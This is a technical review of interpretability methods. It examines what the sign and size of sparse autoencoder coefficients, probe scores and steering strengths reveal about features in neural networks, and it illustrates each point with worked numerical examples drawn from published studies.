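Doubling a feature's vector and halving its coefficient leaves the activation unchanged, so the size of a coefficient is meaningful only once the vector's length is fixed. Most SAEs fix it at 1. *Beyond Task Success* (2026), which applies SAEs to models that control robots, gives this as the reason why a coefficient measures the strength of a feature. But its SAEs also centre each activation and divide it by its own length. Leaving the centring aside, (3, 4) and (6, 8) both become (0.6, 0.8), so both get a coefficient of 1 on u. The coefficient therefore measures how much of the activation u accounts for, and doesn't change when the whole activation doubles.

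Unit vectors make the coefficients of different features comparable as distances, but not as intensities. Suppose the latent for the Golden Gate Bridge peaks at 5 and the latent for French often reaches 50. A coefficient of 5 is then the strongest possible activation for the bridge but a weak one for French. Dividing each coefficient by its latent's maximum would help, although the maximum depends on which texts the researcher collected.

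A line has no unit, so it can't support any statement about intensity until someone adds one. For a ray or a signed direction, ratios don't depend on the unit, because 10u is twice 5u however long the vector u is. But ratios do depend on where zero is, which is why 20 °C is not twice as hot as 10 °C. If the feature's true zero lies at 4u, then 10u contains 6 units of the feature and 5u contains 1.

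### How a sparsity penalty shrinks coefficients

The penalty that makes many SAEs sparse also makes their coefficients too small. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) writes the usual version, called an L1 penalty, as λ times the sum of the coefficients' absolute values. Suppose the activation is a·u and one latent has the decoder vector u. If its coefficient is z, the loss is (a − z)² + λz. The slope of this expression is zero at z = a − λ/2, so the best coefficient is lower than the true one by λ/2, or zero if that would make it negative. With λ = 2:

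| True coefficient | Best coefficient under the penalty |
|---|---|
| 5 | 4 |
| 2 | 1 |
| 0.8 | 0 |

For the first row, the exact answer of 5 has a loss of 0 + 10 = 10, while 4 has a lower loss of 1 + 8 = 9. Researchers call this bias "shrinkage". It subtracts 1 from each active coefficient, which changes their ratios, whereas a change of unit would preserve them. The first true coefficient is 2.5 times the second, but the SAE's first coefficient is 4 times its second. In this simple case, one could add 1 back to every active latent, but that would not recover the 0.8, because its latent is inactive.

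*Finding Manifolds With Bilinear Autoencoders* (2025) argues that such penalties push every coefficient towards zero, when the goal is only for a few to stand out. It uses a penalty that doesn't change when all the coefficients double. TopK SAEs avoid the problem by limiting the number of active latents without penalizing their size.

Overlapping features distort coefficients even without a penalty. Suppose the vector for "animal" is (2, 0) and the vector for "mammal" is (2, 1). An SAE can reconstruct the activation (2, 1) with the mammal latent alone. Adding any of the animal latent would overshoot, so its coefficient is zero even in a text about a mammal. Park et al. warn that related concepts have overlapping vectors like these, which SAEs may struggle to separate. A low coefficient in an SAE is therefore weak evidence that the network holds little of the feature.

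### Activation levels and the relevance of a concept

Comparing a latent's coefficient with how much of the concept a text contains would test this, but it requires an independent measure of the concept. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) trained an SAE on a one-layer transformer and extracted many interpretable features. They could compute such a measure for a few simple concepts. For example, they modelled DNA sequences as random strings of DNA's letters and used that model to score texts.

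No such formula exists for a topic like brain science. In 2024, Anthropic instead asked versions of Claude to rate from 0 to 10 how relevant a concept was to a short text, based on how often the text mentioned the concept and how central it was. Ratings from different versions rarely differed by more than two points, and human spot checks supported them. Claude 3 Haiku tended to give all-or-nothing ratings.

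Texts that activated a latent usually contained its concept, but how relevant the concept was to the text varied. This is consistent with a graded feature, but to establish one, the coefficient would also have to rise with relevance.

The researchers then collected ratings for 160,000 snippets of 128 tokens for each of four concepts, though the Golden Gate Bridge was too rare to yield enough data. They measured how often a latent was active anywhere in a snippet when its concept was present, which tests for the concept's presence rather than its degree. They also found some evidence that several latents share a broad topic. If so, the topic's intensity might be spread across the group, and no single coefficient would measure it.

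### Coefficients of zero or one

A more drastic test is to remove all differences in size between active coefficients. Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025), in *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, trained dictionaries whose coefficients can only be 0 or 1. On each token, the encoder keeps the k largest values, as in a TopK SAE, and then sets the positive ones to 1. If all the useful information lies in which features are present, this step should lose none of it.

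Most of the experiments used transcoders, which resemble SAEs but predict a model component's output from its input. The decoder vectors could have any length. A binary latent contributed either nothing or one fixed vector, so its possible contributions were two points on a ray instead of the whole ray.

The language model's predictions were worse when the binary transcoders' output replaced the original than when the continuous transcoders' output did. The sizes of the coefficients therefore carry information that the model uses, but that information need not be about intensity. Quirke and colleagues give the example of a continuous latent in SmolLM2-135M, a small language model. In the top 70% of its range, the latent was active inside the documentation strings of Python code, but lower down it was active in all sorts of texts. Its meaning was therefore fairly stable over most of the ray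 but was lost near the origin.

A defender of rays could answer that the weak activations are interference and that the feature begins at a threshold above zero. A latent with a dead zone below that threshold would remove the weak activations. The binary dictionaries don't test this reply, because they raise weak activations to 1 instead of removing them.

To measure interpretability, Quirke and colleagues sampled 400 latents from four layers. Llama 3.1 wrote an explanation of each latent, then used it to judge whether highlighted tokens in new texts would activate the latent. Binary latents scored as well as or better than continuous ones at every layer and sparsity level. But when latents were weighted by how often they were active, the continuous ones scored slightly higher.

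The difference comes from a group of binary latents that are active unusually often and are hard to interpret. The most frequent one in layer 9 was active on more than half of all tokens, whereas no continuous latent there exceeded 10%. Quirke and colleagues suspect that these frequent latents hold the information that continuous latents would store in their weak activations. If so, making the latents binary only moves the hard-to-interpret information elsewhere.

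They also trained simple classifiers to recognise concepts from a few latents. Higher scores are better:

| Layer | Continuous | Binary |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 69.4 | 64.5 |
| 9 | 60.3 | 66.9 |
| 18 | 64.7 | 68.2 |
| 27 | 74.7 | 76.4 |

Quirke and colleagues write that the binary transcoders did worse on this test until both kinds had further training, but in their table that is true only for layer 0. Knowing which latents are active seems to be about as useful for recognising concepts as knowing how active they are. The comparison is imperfect because binary dictionaries are harder to train, which may explain some of the lost accuracy.

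A coefficient can have more than two levels without being continuous. Quirke and colleagues mention earlier work that rounded SAE coefficients to 8 bits, or 256 levels, to store them efficiently. Dictionaries with four or sixteen levels would show more clearly how much gradation the features need.

### Quantities that come in degrees

Most of these tests use concepts that a text either contains or lacks. If the size of a coefficient ever measures intensity, it should do so for quantities such as temperature or the strength of an emotion.

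Kozlowski and Boutyline's antonym axes are the most direct evidence that the size of a coefficient measures intensity. A word's position along an axis such as soft–hard correlated with people's ratings of it, so distance tracked degree at least roughly. According to *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026), earlier work also found a single direction for positive and negative sentiment that worked across several tasks. Both findings concern axes with two ends, so they support graded signed directions more than graded rays.

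For emotions, intensity may depend partly on a vector's direction. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* describes a study of 171 emotion vectors in Claude Sonnet 4.5. The main axes among them were valence (unpleasant to pleasant) and arousal (calm to excited). If contentment lies at (3, −1) on these axes and elation at (3, 3), scaling the contentment vector cannot produce the elation vector. The network would then represent elation, which one might call a more intense form of happiness, as a different mixture of valence and arousal.

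Temperature shows how the answer can depend on the vector. Goodfire found that SAEs trained on real models spread a curved quantity over several latents, each covering a region of the curve. Suppose that cold, mild and hot weather lie on an arc:

| Weather | Activation | Dot product with (1, 0) | Dot product with (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cold | (0.6, −0.8) | 0.6 | −0.8 |
| Mild | (1, 0) | 1 | 0 |
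| Hot | (0.6, 0.8) | 0.6 | 0.8 |

A latent along (1, 0) measures how close the weather is to mild and gives the same value for cold and hot. Projecting onto (0, 1) puts cold, mild and hot in order. So the network can represent a graded quantity along a signed direction, while the coefficient of an individual SAE latent measures something else.

### Sequences stored by magnitude

The strongest counterexample comes from networks in which scaling a vector changes what it represents. In *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, Csordás, Manning and colleagues (2024) studied gated recurrent units (GRUs), which process a sequence one symbol at a time and store all information about earlier symbols in one vector. The networks had to read up to nine random symbols from an alphabet of 30 and then repeat them in order.

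To do this, a network has to store which symbol came in which position. Csordás and colleagues found that the smallest networks, which had only 48 or 64 dimensions, use about one direction per symbol and store the position as a scale, with later symbols at smaller scales. Using a different direction for every combination of 30 symbols and nine positions would take 270 directions, far more than these networks have dimensions.

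Suppose symbol A has the vector (1, 0) and B has (0, 1), and the scales for the first three positions are 1, 0.1 and 0.01. The sequence A, B gives (1, 0.1), while B, A gives (0.1, 1). The sequence A, B, A gives (1.01, 0.1). To read this last sequence back, the network outputs the symbol with the largest entry, A, and subtracts (1, 0). That leaves (0.01, 0.1), so the next symbol is B. Subtracting (0, 0.1) leaves (0.01, 0), so the third symbol is A. Csordás and colleagues call these encodings "onion representations" because the network peels off one layer at a time.

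They tested this by editing the stored vector so that the network would repeat a different symbol at a chosen position. One method assumed a separate linear subspace for each position, and another assumed one for each pair of neighbouring symbols. The onion method added the difference between two learned symbol vectors, scaled for the position. The table gives the percentage of successful edits, averaged over five networks of each size.

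| Method | 48 dimensions | 64 | 128 | 256 | 512 | 1,024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Subspace per position | 0 | 0 | 1 | 18 | 91 | 100 |
| Subspace per pair | 1 | 1 | 54 | 97 | 100 | 100 |
| Onion | 83 | 87 | 89 | 91 | 95 | 94 |

In the smallest networks, only the onion method worked. Its accuracy fell to 21% when Csordás and colleagues fixed the terms that let it learn how the scale changes with position. Even nonlinear probes failed to read the whole sequence at once from 64-dimensional networks. The larger networks had room to store each position in its own subspace and did so, although the onion edits also worked on them.

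In an onion representation, (1, 0) and (0.1, 0) lie on the same ray but mean "A came first" and "A came second", so the size of the coefficient encodes position rather than intensity. The sign can't distinguish the two meanings either, since both coefficients are positive. The line still identifies the symbol, but projecting it out of (1.01, 0.1) leaves (0, 0.1), which erases A from both of its positions. Contributions still add, so of Olah's two properties, only intensity as scaling fails.

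A later study, *Binding Phoneme Identity to Position in Neural Models and the Human Brain* (2026), examined a recurrent network trained to repeat words and found that a speech sound's contribution does shrink with its position but does not accurately keep its direction. The study proposes a "spiral" in which the vector turns as it shrinks. The original onion edits do not rule this out, because they learned a separate scale for each entry of the vector. Scales of 0.5 and 0.1, for example, change (1, 1) to (0.5, 0.1), which is shorter and points in a different direction. If position depends partly on angle, the representation is closer to Olah's picture than the onion is.

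Nobody seems to have demonstrated anything similar in a large language model. Csordás and colleagues suspect that transformers could develop such representations, since they also have to fit many features into limited space, but they did not test any transformers. They also point out that most methods for intervening on networks target only linear representations, so researchers could have missed a case. However, transformers may have less need for the onion scheme, which suits memories that a network reads back in a fixed order, because attention gives them direct access to earlier words.

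### Attributes with a vector of definite length

One could also describe an onion representation as a set of features that are each present or absent. For example, "A came first" has the vector (1, 0), "A came second" has (0.1, 0), and their coefficients are always 0 or 1. A vector's length then helps determine which feature it represents. Park et al. reached a similar idea for ordinary word attributes by a different route.

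In their earlier framework, the vector for a concept had "no notion of magnitude", which makes combining vectors awkward. If the directions for "animal" and "plant" are (1, 0) and (0, 1), the contrast between them might be (1, −1) or (3, −1), depending on the lengths of the two vectors.

To solve this, Park et al. require that steering towards "animal" not favour one animal over another. As before, the probability of a word is proportional to exp(h·g), where g is now the word's vector in suitably transformed coordinates. Adding αu to h changes the log-odds of "dog" against "cat" by α(u·g("dog") − u·g("cat")). This change must be zero, so every animal word has the same dot product, b, with u. By the same reasoning, all other words share a single value, and a suitable choice of origin makes it zero. Park et al. then give the animal vector length b.

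Suppose u = (1, 0) and the word vectors are (2, 1) for "dog", (2, −1) for "cat" and (0, 1) for "table". The dot products with u are 2, 2 and 0, so b is 2 and the animal vector is (2, 0). Dividing each word's dot product with the animal vector by that vector's squared length, 4, gives 1, 1 and 0, so in the theory "cat" is as much an animal as "dog" is.

They tested this on the last layer of Gemma-2B with 593 noun categories and 364 verb categories from WordNet, a database that arranges English words in a hierarchy. For each category, they estimated the vector from 70% of its words and measured the rest. For nouns, the held-out words had values near 1 on average, and random words had values near 0. When they shuffled the word vectors, the held-out words also fell to about 0. Results for LLaMA-3-8B were similar.

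*Intricacies of feature geometry in large language models*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, found that other results of Park et al. also appear for nonsense categories and even for untrained word vectors, because Park et al. first whiten the vectors and the space has many dimensions. It mainly disputes the claims about right angles and polytopes, but part of the argument also applies to length. If a model had at least as many dimensions as words, whitening could make all the word vectors perpendicular, and any invented category would get a vector with a constant value on its members and zero elsewhere. This doesn't follow automatically for Gemma-2B, which has about 256,000 tokens and 2,048 dimensions, and an invented category should not predict the values of held-out words. The shuffled control suggests that the real categories pass a test that arbitrary ones fail.

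For such an attribute, a word has either none of the feature or exactly one unit of it, so a ray and a signed direction both allow too many values. For the text so far, which h represents, α can take any value, because adding α times the animal vector to h multiplies the odds of any animal word against any non-animal word by exp(αb²). In the example, b² is 4, so an α of 0.5 multiplies the odds by about 7. Here α is best understood as confidence that an animal word comes next, even though being an animal has no degrees.

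Like the earlier framework, this one applies only to the last layer and to single tokens, so it can't handle multi-token names such as "Babe Ruth", as *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) points out.

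## What the sign and size of a probe's output mean

A researcher fits a probe to predict labels, so the sign and size of its output depend on the labels as well as on the network. This makes the output different from a coefficient, which is also one signed number for each activation but is meant to describe how much of a feature the activation contains.

### A score in log-odds

The most common probe is a logistic regression. A researcher labels each training activation 1 or 0, then fits w and b so that the probability of label 1 is

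P(1 | h) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(w·h + b)))

The score w·h + b is then the log-odds, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the probability of label 1 to the probability of label 0. A score of zero means both labels are equally likely, and the activations with this score form the decision boundary.

Suppose label 1 means a favourable film review, and the fitted probe has w = (0.6, 0.8) and b = −1. The ReLU latent in the earlier example had the same weights and bias, so the probe's scores equal the latent's values before the ReLU.

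| Activation | Score | Probability of label 1 | Score with labels swapped | Score with w and b doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (3, 4) | 4 | 98% | −4 | 8 |
| (−1.2, −1.6) | −3 | 5% | 3 | −6 |
| (1, 0) | −0.4 | 40% | 0.4 | −0.8 |

Which class gets positive scores depends only on which one the researcher labeled 1. Swapping the labels flips the signs of w and b, and therefore of every score, but the probe still puts each review in the same class.

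What a negative score means depends on which texts were labelled 0. If a probe was trained to separate favourable reviews from hostile ones, a score of −3 is evidence of hostility. If the texts labelled 0 included weather reports and recipes, the same score is only evidence that the text is not a favourable review. A probe for the Golden Gate Bridge gives most texts a negative score even if the feature is a ray, so negative scores don't show that a feature has an opposite pole.

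The position of zero also depends on the balance of favourable and unfavourable reviews in the training set. If there were nine favourable reviews for every unfavourable one, instead of equal numbers, b would rise by about ln 9, or 2.2. The score of (1, 0) would rise from −0.4 to 1.8, and the probe would classify it as favourable.

The size of the score depends on the length of w, which reflects how well the labels separate the activations. Suppose favourable reviews average 3 along u, unfavourable ones average −3, and both groups are normally distributed with standard deviation s. The log-odds then rise by 6/s² for each unit along u. An activation at 2u gets a score of 1.3 if s is 3, but 12 if s is 1, because the groups overlap less.

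If the classes don't overlap, a longer w always fits the labels better, so its length depends on how heavily the researcher penalises long weights. Language model activations often separate this way, because they can have more dimensions than the training set has examples. The penalty can also affect the direction of w. Sadeghi and Becker (2026) note in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* that when the classes don't overlap, w approaches the direction that leaves the widest gap between them as the penalty shrinks to zero.

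A probe's score measures the evidence for a label. "Pleasant enough" and "the best film of the year" both have label 1, so training doesn't require the second to score higher, though it might. A researcher who wants to read the score as intensity has to check it against graded ratings or fit the probe to a graded quantity. *Decoding Task Progress from VLA Representations* (2026), which concerns models that control robots, takes the second approach and fits a linear probe to a number, so the probe's output has the units of that number.

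### Why a probe is not a feature vector

A probe's weights and a feature vector are both lists of n numbers, but a feature vector is a displacement that one can add to an activation, while a probe is a function that turns an activation into a number. Such functions belong to a separate space, called the dual space of V.

A displacement v between two activations and a probe's weight vector w change differently when the coordinates change. Suppose h' = Ah, where A = diag(2, 1) doubles the first entry of every activation h. The first entry of v also doubles, so v becomes Av, but the first entry of w must halve for the probe to give the same outputs. For any invertible A, w becomes the inverse transpose of A times w.

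| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Activation h | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Displacement v | (1, 1) | (2, 1) |
| Probe w | (1, 1) | (0.5, 1) |
| Readout w·h | 2 | 2 |

The displacement and the probe had identical entries before the change, but the cosine between them is now 0.8, so they are no longer parallel. Similarly, switching from metres to centimetres multiplies the measured length of a piece of cloth by 100 but divides its price per unit of length by 100.

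Yao and colleagues prove that no rule for turning probes into displacements works consistently under every invertible change of coordinates, except the rule that turns every probe into zero. Converting a probe w into a displacement requires an inner product, which defines lengths and angles. The matching displacement is the vector whose inner product with any activation equals the probe's readout. Under the ordinary dot product, this vector has the same entries as w. In the new coordinates, the same inner product weights the product of the first entries by one quarter. The vector that matches (0.5, 1) is therefore (2, 1), since ¼·2·x + 1·y = 0.5x + y.

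Comparing a probe's weights w with a steering vector v by cosine requires only a way to measure angles, while adding w to an activation also requires a common scale for their lengths. If every activation is doubled, v doubles and w must halve to keep the probe's output the same, so the angle between them stays fixed but their relative lengths change. Yao and colleagues point to work by Bhalla and others that uses probe weights in both ways.

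The best probe can differ from the displacement even in fixed coordinates. *LLM Probing with Contrastive Eigenproblems* (Schouten and Bloem, 2025) considers pairs of inputs that differ only in one binary feature. It compares the vector from the first activation in each pair to the second with the vector perpendicular to the boundary that separates them. The two vectors are parallel if the model represents its other features at right angles to the displacement, but otherwise they can differ. They differed in this reference's first example, where the accurate probe for the feature along u was (0, 1.25).

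### Probes trained without labels

Contrast-consistent search (CCS), which *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (2022) introduced, looks for a truth direction without any labels. A researcher pairs each question with both answers, as in "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records an activation for each. The probe turns these into two numbers, p⁺ and p⁻, which should behave like the probabilities that each answer is true. Training minimises the average of

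(p⁺ + p⁻ − 1)² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second penalises the uninformative solution in which both are always 0.5.

If a probe gives 0.9 and 0.1, reversing the signs of w and b gives 0.1 and 0.9. The loss is 0.01 either way, so a probe for truth and a probe for falsehood fit equally well. The loss differs slightly when the probabilities don't add up to 1. For example, it is 0.05 for 0.9 and 0.2, but 0.02 for the reversed values, 0.1 and 0.8. This difference favours the orientation whose probabilities add up to less than 1, whether or not that orientation represents truth. Schouten and Bloem use a symmetric version of the second term, which makes the loss 0.02 in both cases.

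CCS thus finds an axis without determining which end means "true". It does fix the zero point, because the first term pushes the scores of the two answers to equal distances on either side of zero.

Choosing the sign requires further information. According to *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (2023), the usual approach is to compare the probe's answers with the correct ones and reverse the probe if it is right less than half the time. This takes only one bit of information, but it is still supervision. It also prevents accuracy on those questions from falling below 50%, so a result slightly above 50% is weak evidence that the probe has found anything.

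*Comparing Optimization Targets for Contrast-Consistent Search* (2023) mentions that the original work also described a way to choose the sign without labels, using conjunctions. Joining a true statement to a false one with "and" makes a false statement, so one could join a statement from each end of the axis and label the end where the result falls as false.

Finding the wrong axis is worse than choosing the wrong sign. Schouten and Bloem trained CCS probes on layer 16 of Llama-2-7B from 30 random starting points per dataset. The probes averaged 99% accuracy on statements about cities but only 54% on RTE, a set of questions about whether one sentence implies another. They argue that CCS fails on datasets whose pairs don't isolate a single contrasting feature.

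They found that the second term of the loss also favours directions along which activations vary more. A direction along which activations barely vary gives both answers a score near zero, so their probabilities add up to about 1 whatever the direction represents. With the first term alone, accuracy on the datasets where CCS had worked well fell to between 60% and 70%, and fixing the length of w did not restore it.

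Schouten and Bloem replaced the loss with an eigenvalue problem to find directions in which the sum of the two scores is small relative to how much they vary. The sign is still arbitrary, as it is with principal components.

*Truth-value judgment in language models* (2024) observes that the confidence of a CCS probe depends only on the length of w, and the second term of the loss favors a longer w. Outputs of 0.99 are therefore not necessarily correct 99% of the time.

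### Why adding a probe can shift unrelated outputs

Researchers often steer a model by adding tw to an activation h, where w is a probe's weight vector and t is a positive number. In *The Information Geometry of Softmax*, Park, Nief and colleagues (2026) call this a "type mismatch", because h is in V and tw is in the dual space. They study the last layer, where a word with vector γ has probability proportional to exp(h·γ). Adding tw to h multiplies this exponential by exp(t(w·γ)) for every word, even words unrelated to the concept.

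Suppose the text is "He is my", and the only possible next words are "father", "mother" and "friend", with vectors (0, 0), (1, 0) and (1, 1). The log-odds of "mother" against "father" are h·(1, 0), so w = (1, 0) is a perfect probe for male⇒female. We want to raise its score from −1.1 to 1.1, which changes those odds from 1:3 to 3:1.

| | Activation | "father" | "mother" | "friend" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
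| Start | (−1.1, 0) | 60% | 20% | 20% |
| After adding 2.2w | (1.1, 0) | 14% | 43% | 43% |
| After dual steering | (1.1, −1.1) | 20% | 60% | 20% |

Adding the probe produces the desired odds but also makes "friend" twice as likely, because the vectors for "friend" and "mother" have the same dot product with w.

Park, Nief and colleagues instead propose dual steering, which adds a multiple of w to the average of the word vectors, weighted by the words' probabilities. This average is in the same space as w. It starts at 0.6·(0, 0) + 0.2·(1, 0) + 0.2·(1, 1) = (0.4, 0.2), and adding 0.4w moves it to (0.8, 0.2). The only activation that produces this average is (1.1, −1.1), which leaves the probability of "friend" at 20%. The activation has moved by (2.2, −1.1), which is not parallel to w.

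Of all activations with the desired score, dual steering provably reaches the one whose predictions differ least from the original predictions. The difference here is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another. If the concept also varies independently of everything else in the output, dual steering preserves the rest of the output as well as possible.

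In practice, the method takes many small steps Δh, each of which solves

C·Δh = εw

where ε is a small number and C is the covariance matrix of the word vectors under the current probabilities. C thus acts as the inner product that converts the probe into a displacement. Because C changes as the activation moves, the conversion changes along the way. If the model puts nearly all its probability on a few words, C can be impossible to invert, so the method adds a small multiple of the identity matrix to it.

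Park, Nief and colleagues compared dual steering with adding the probe, using the language model Gemma-3-4B and MetaCLIP-2, which matches images to captions. The concepts included verb endings, English⇒French and dog⇒cat. Both methods could raise the probability of the target concept to almost 1. As that probability rose, dual steering kept more probability on the relevant word or image pairs and changed the probabilities and ranking of other outputs less. When they steered "a photo of one cat" towards dogs by adding the probe, the top result partway through was an image of both a cat and a dog.

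Ordinary addition did better when the added vector was the difference between mean activations. With this vector, addition changed unrelated probabilities only slightly for several concepts, although their ranking could still shift. This fits the distinction between the two kinds of object, since a difference between activations is already a displacement.

The theorem assumes that the probe's score fixes the probability of the concept at every activation, but this did not fully hold in the experiments. Activations that dual steering had moved usually gave the concept a lower probability than ordinary activations with the same score. The method also applies only to the last layer.

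### When a readable property can also be changed

A researcher can always move an activation along w until the probe gives a chosen score. In the film example, adding 7w to (−1.2, −1.6) gives (3, 4) and raises the score from −3 to 4. The score changes by arithmetic alone, so the change can't show that the model uses the property. *Decoding Task Progress* therefore proposes a separate test: shifting an activation until the probe gives a chosen value, then comparing the model's actions with those it would produce for an input that really had that value.

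Researchers now widely recognise the need for a separate test. *Representation Without Control* (2026) warns that a variable can be linearly readable without causally affecting the model's output. *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering* (2026) reports failures of medical language models that could be read from activations but not corrected by adding a fixed vector. Similarly, Guerner and colleagues could partly erase French gender but could not control it.

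*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (Billa, 2026) uses the logit lens to predict which properties will respond to steering. The logit lens applies the model's final output step to activations from earlier layers, and Billa measures how often the correct next word ranks first. In Gemma-2-2B, a trained logistic probe was more than 93% accurate at every layer, but steering at early layers had no effect. Logit lens accuracy predicted the effect of steering much better. Across 24 pairs of opposing categories, its highest value at any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest effect of steering, depending on the model.

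The proposed explanation is that steering with a difference-in-means vector works where the vector already points towards the desired word in the model's output step. A probe can use any difference between the classes, including differences that don't affect the output.

Part of the correlation comes from categories where both the logit lens and steering failed completely. Without those categories, the correlation fell to about 0.5 in two smaller models but stayed above 0.8 in three others. All the tasks also had one-word answers.

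*Steerable but Not Decodable* (2026) found the reverse pattern, in which adding a vector could make a model perform a task even where the logit lens could not decode the answer. This might happen if later layers transform the vector before it reaches the output. Failure under the logit lens is therefore a reason to doubt that a vector can steer the model, but it doesn't rule out steering.

Even when a property responds to steering, the best probe may not be the best vector to add. Sadeghi and Becker tested this for truthfulness and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They compared vectors of the form

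w_λ ∝ (Σ + λI)⁻¹Δμ

where Δμ is the difference-in-means vector, Σ is the covariance of activations within each class, I is the identity matrix and λ is a positive number. If Δμ = (1, 1) and Σ = diag(4, 1), a λ near zero gives a vector parallel to (0.25, 1). This discounts the first entry, which varies widely among texts with the same label and so is less useful for telling the classes apart. A very large λ gives a vector parallel to (1, 1), the difference in means itself.

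They scaled each vector to change the model's predictions on neutral sentences by the same amount. In all six combinations of model and concept, the vector that steered best was closer to the difference in means than the one that probed best. This also held in 59 of 60 cases when they varied the layer. For sentiment, a vector between the two extremes steered 27–56% more strongly than the difference in means, but this advantage shrank or disappeared when the probing and steering texts matched. They computed their probes with the formula above, so the results may not hold exactly for trained logistic probes.

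*Decoder-as-a-Probe* (2026) reports a similar result in models that process both images and text. One existing method could read concepts but was "remarkably poor at steering". Steering was meant to change only an object's attributes, but steering with a conventionally trained probe changed the model's name for the object about four times as often as the paper's proposed method did.

Sadeghi and Becker also transferred vectors between models, using linear maps fitted on neutral text. As the coordinate rules above require, they sent displacements through the map from the first model to the second, and probes through the transpose of the map from the second model to the first. The transferred probes kept 81–91% of the above-chance performance of the second model's own probes. In 11 of 12 pairs of models, the transferred difference in means kept a smaller share of its steering effect than the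 probe kept of its performance. This is only a tendency, because nine of the pairs were inconclusive by criteria set in advance.

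## What steering strength reveals about sign and scale

Varying the sign and size of the steering coefficient α gives indirect evidence about whether a feature is a direction, a ray or a line. If a feature has two poles, a negative α should bring out the opposite concept, and if size measures intensity, a larger α should bring out more of the concept. The evidence is indirect because the rest of the network turns the shifted activation into text, which adds effects unrelated to the feature.

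### What a strength of 5 means

A strength has no fixed unit. Adding 2·(3, 4) and adding 10·(0.6, 0.8) both move an activation by (6, 8), so the same push has a strength of 2 with one vector and 10 with the other. The activation's own length matters too, because later components read a normalised copy of it. Adding (5, 0) to (0, 5) turns the activation by 45 degrees, but adding it to (0, 50) turns it by less than 6. To compare strengths across experiments, one needs the ratio

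α‖v‖ / ‖h‖

where ‖v‖ and ‖h‖ are the lengths of the two vectors. The ratio is 1 in the first case and 0.1 in the second.

Published steering strengths are hard to compare without knowing the length of the steering vector v. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) tested 23 methods of controlling a model, most of them forms of steering. On the same model, it tried strengths from 0.04 to 1 for one method and from 10 to 1,100 for another. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau, 2026) used α = 200 as its large strength for most experiments, but 2,000 when v was scaled to length 1. Those two settings move the activations equally far only if v originally had length 10.

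A change in a vector's length can also be mistaken for a substantive result. In *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, Bas and Novak (2025) computed difference-in-means vectors for a vegan persona from different numbers of examples. With more examples, the best strength was higher, and the text became incoherent only at higher strengths. They conclude that more data gives a more stable vector, but they also observed that the difference between the two means shrank as the dataset grew. A shorter v needs a larger α to move the activations by the same amount, so the change in length could explain at least part of the increase in strength.

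### Adding a vector and setting a latent

With an SAE, a researcher can instead set a latent to a chosen value, which is often called clamping. Anthropic used this to make Claude 3 Sonnet write about the Golden Gate Bridge. If a latent has decoder vector d, changing its coefficient from z to c adds (c − z)·d to the activation, so the amount added depends on the input because z does.

| Coefficient before | After adding 5d | After setting to 5 | Push from setting |
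|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 5 | 5d |
| 3 | 8 | 5 | 2d |
| 9 | 14 | 5 | −4d |

In the last row, the text already activates the feature strongly, so setting the latent to 5 weakens it, whereas adding always pushes in the same direction.

Setting a feature's coefficient requires a scale with a known zero, which adding a displacement does not. On the ray view, setting a latent to zero removes the feature, which has no negative values. Subtracting 5d from the activation of a text with a coefficient of 3 would overshoot to −2, a value the feature never takes by itself. The theory of Taimeskhanov and colleagues covers only adding.

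### Why most tokens rise and then fall

Taimeskhanov and colleagues analyse a model simple enough to solve exactly. Its vocabulary is divided into groups of tokens, one for each concept, such as lowercase letters, capitals and Greek letters. Each context contains tokens from only one group, and tokens from that group are more likely to come next. The model stores one freely chosen vector h for each context and multiplies it by a matrix to get a score, or logit, for every possible next token. It has no other layers or normalisation, and its predicted probabilities exactly match those in its training data.

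The steering vector v is the difference in means between contexts with the target concept and contexts without it. Because the logits are linear in h, adding α·v adds α times the difference between the two groups' average logits. In a perfectly trained model, logits are log-probabilities up to a constant that cancels. The steered probability of a token z is therefore proportional to

p(z) · exp(α·M(z))

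where p(z) is its original probability and M(z) is its average log-probability in the positive contexts minus its average in the negative ones. M is above zero for tokens of the target concept and zero or below for all others.

Suppose the target concept is joy, and the only tokens are "ecstatic", "happy", "table" and "gloomy", with M equal to 2, 1, 0 and −1 respectively. The last column gives the total for the two joyful tokens.

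| α | "ecstatic" | "happy" | "table" | "gloomy" | Joy in total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −2 | 0% | 0% | 21% | 78% | 0.4% |
| 0 | 2% | 8% | 60% | 30% | 10% |
| 1 | 14% | 20% | 56% | 10% | 34% |
| 2 | 47% | 25% | 26% | 2% | 72% |
| 3 | 78% | 16% | 6% | 0% | 94% |
| 4 | 92% | 7% | 1% | 0% | 99% |

"Happy" becomes more likely until α is about 1.8, then less likely as "ecstatic" gains probability. "Table" peaks much earlier, at about 0.4. A token's probability grows as long as its M is above the average M of all tokens, weighted by their current probabilities. Raising α shifts probability towards tokens with high M, so this average keeps rising, and a token's probability falls once the average passes its M.

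Taimeskhanov and colleagues prove that this pattern holds generally in their model. As steering strength increases, tokens with the highest M, such as "ecstatic", keep becoming more likely, and those with the lowest M, such as "gloomy", keep becoming less likely. The probability of every other token has a single peak, and tokens outside the target concept always peak before tokens inside it.

The probability of "happy" peaks and then falls because probabilities must add up to 1, not because the activation contains less joy. The activation moves steadily along v throughout, and the model has no later layers that could interfere. The peak is therefore not evidence against a linear feature or against treating intensity as scaling.

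### How the target concept grows

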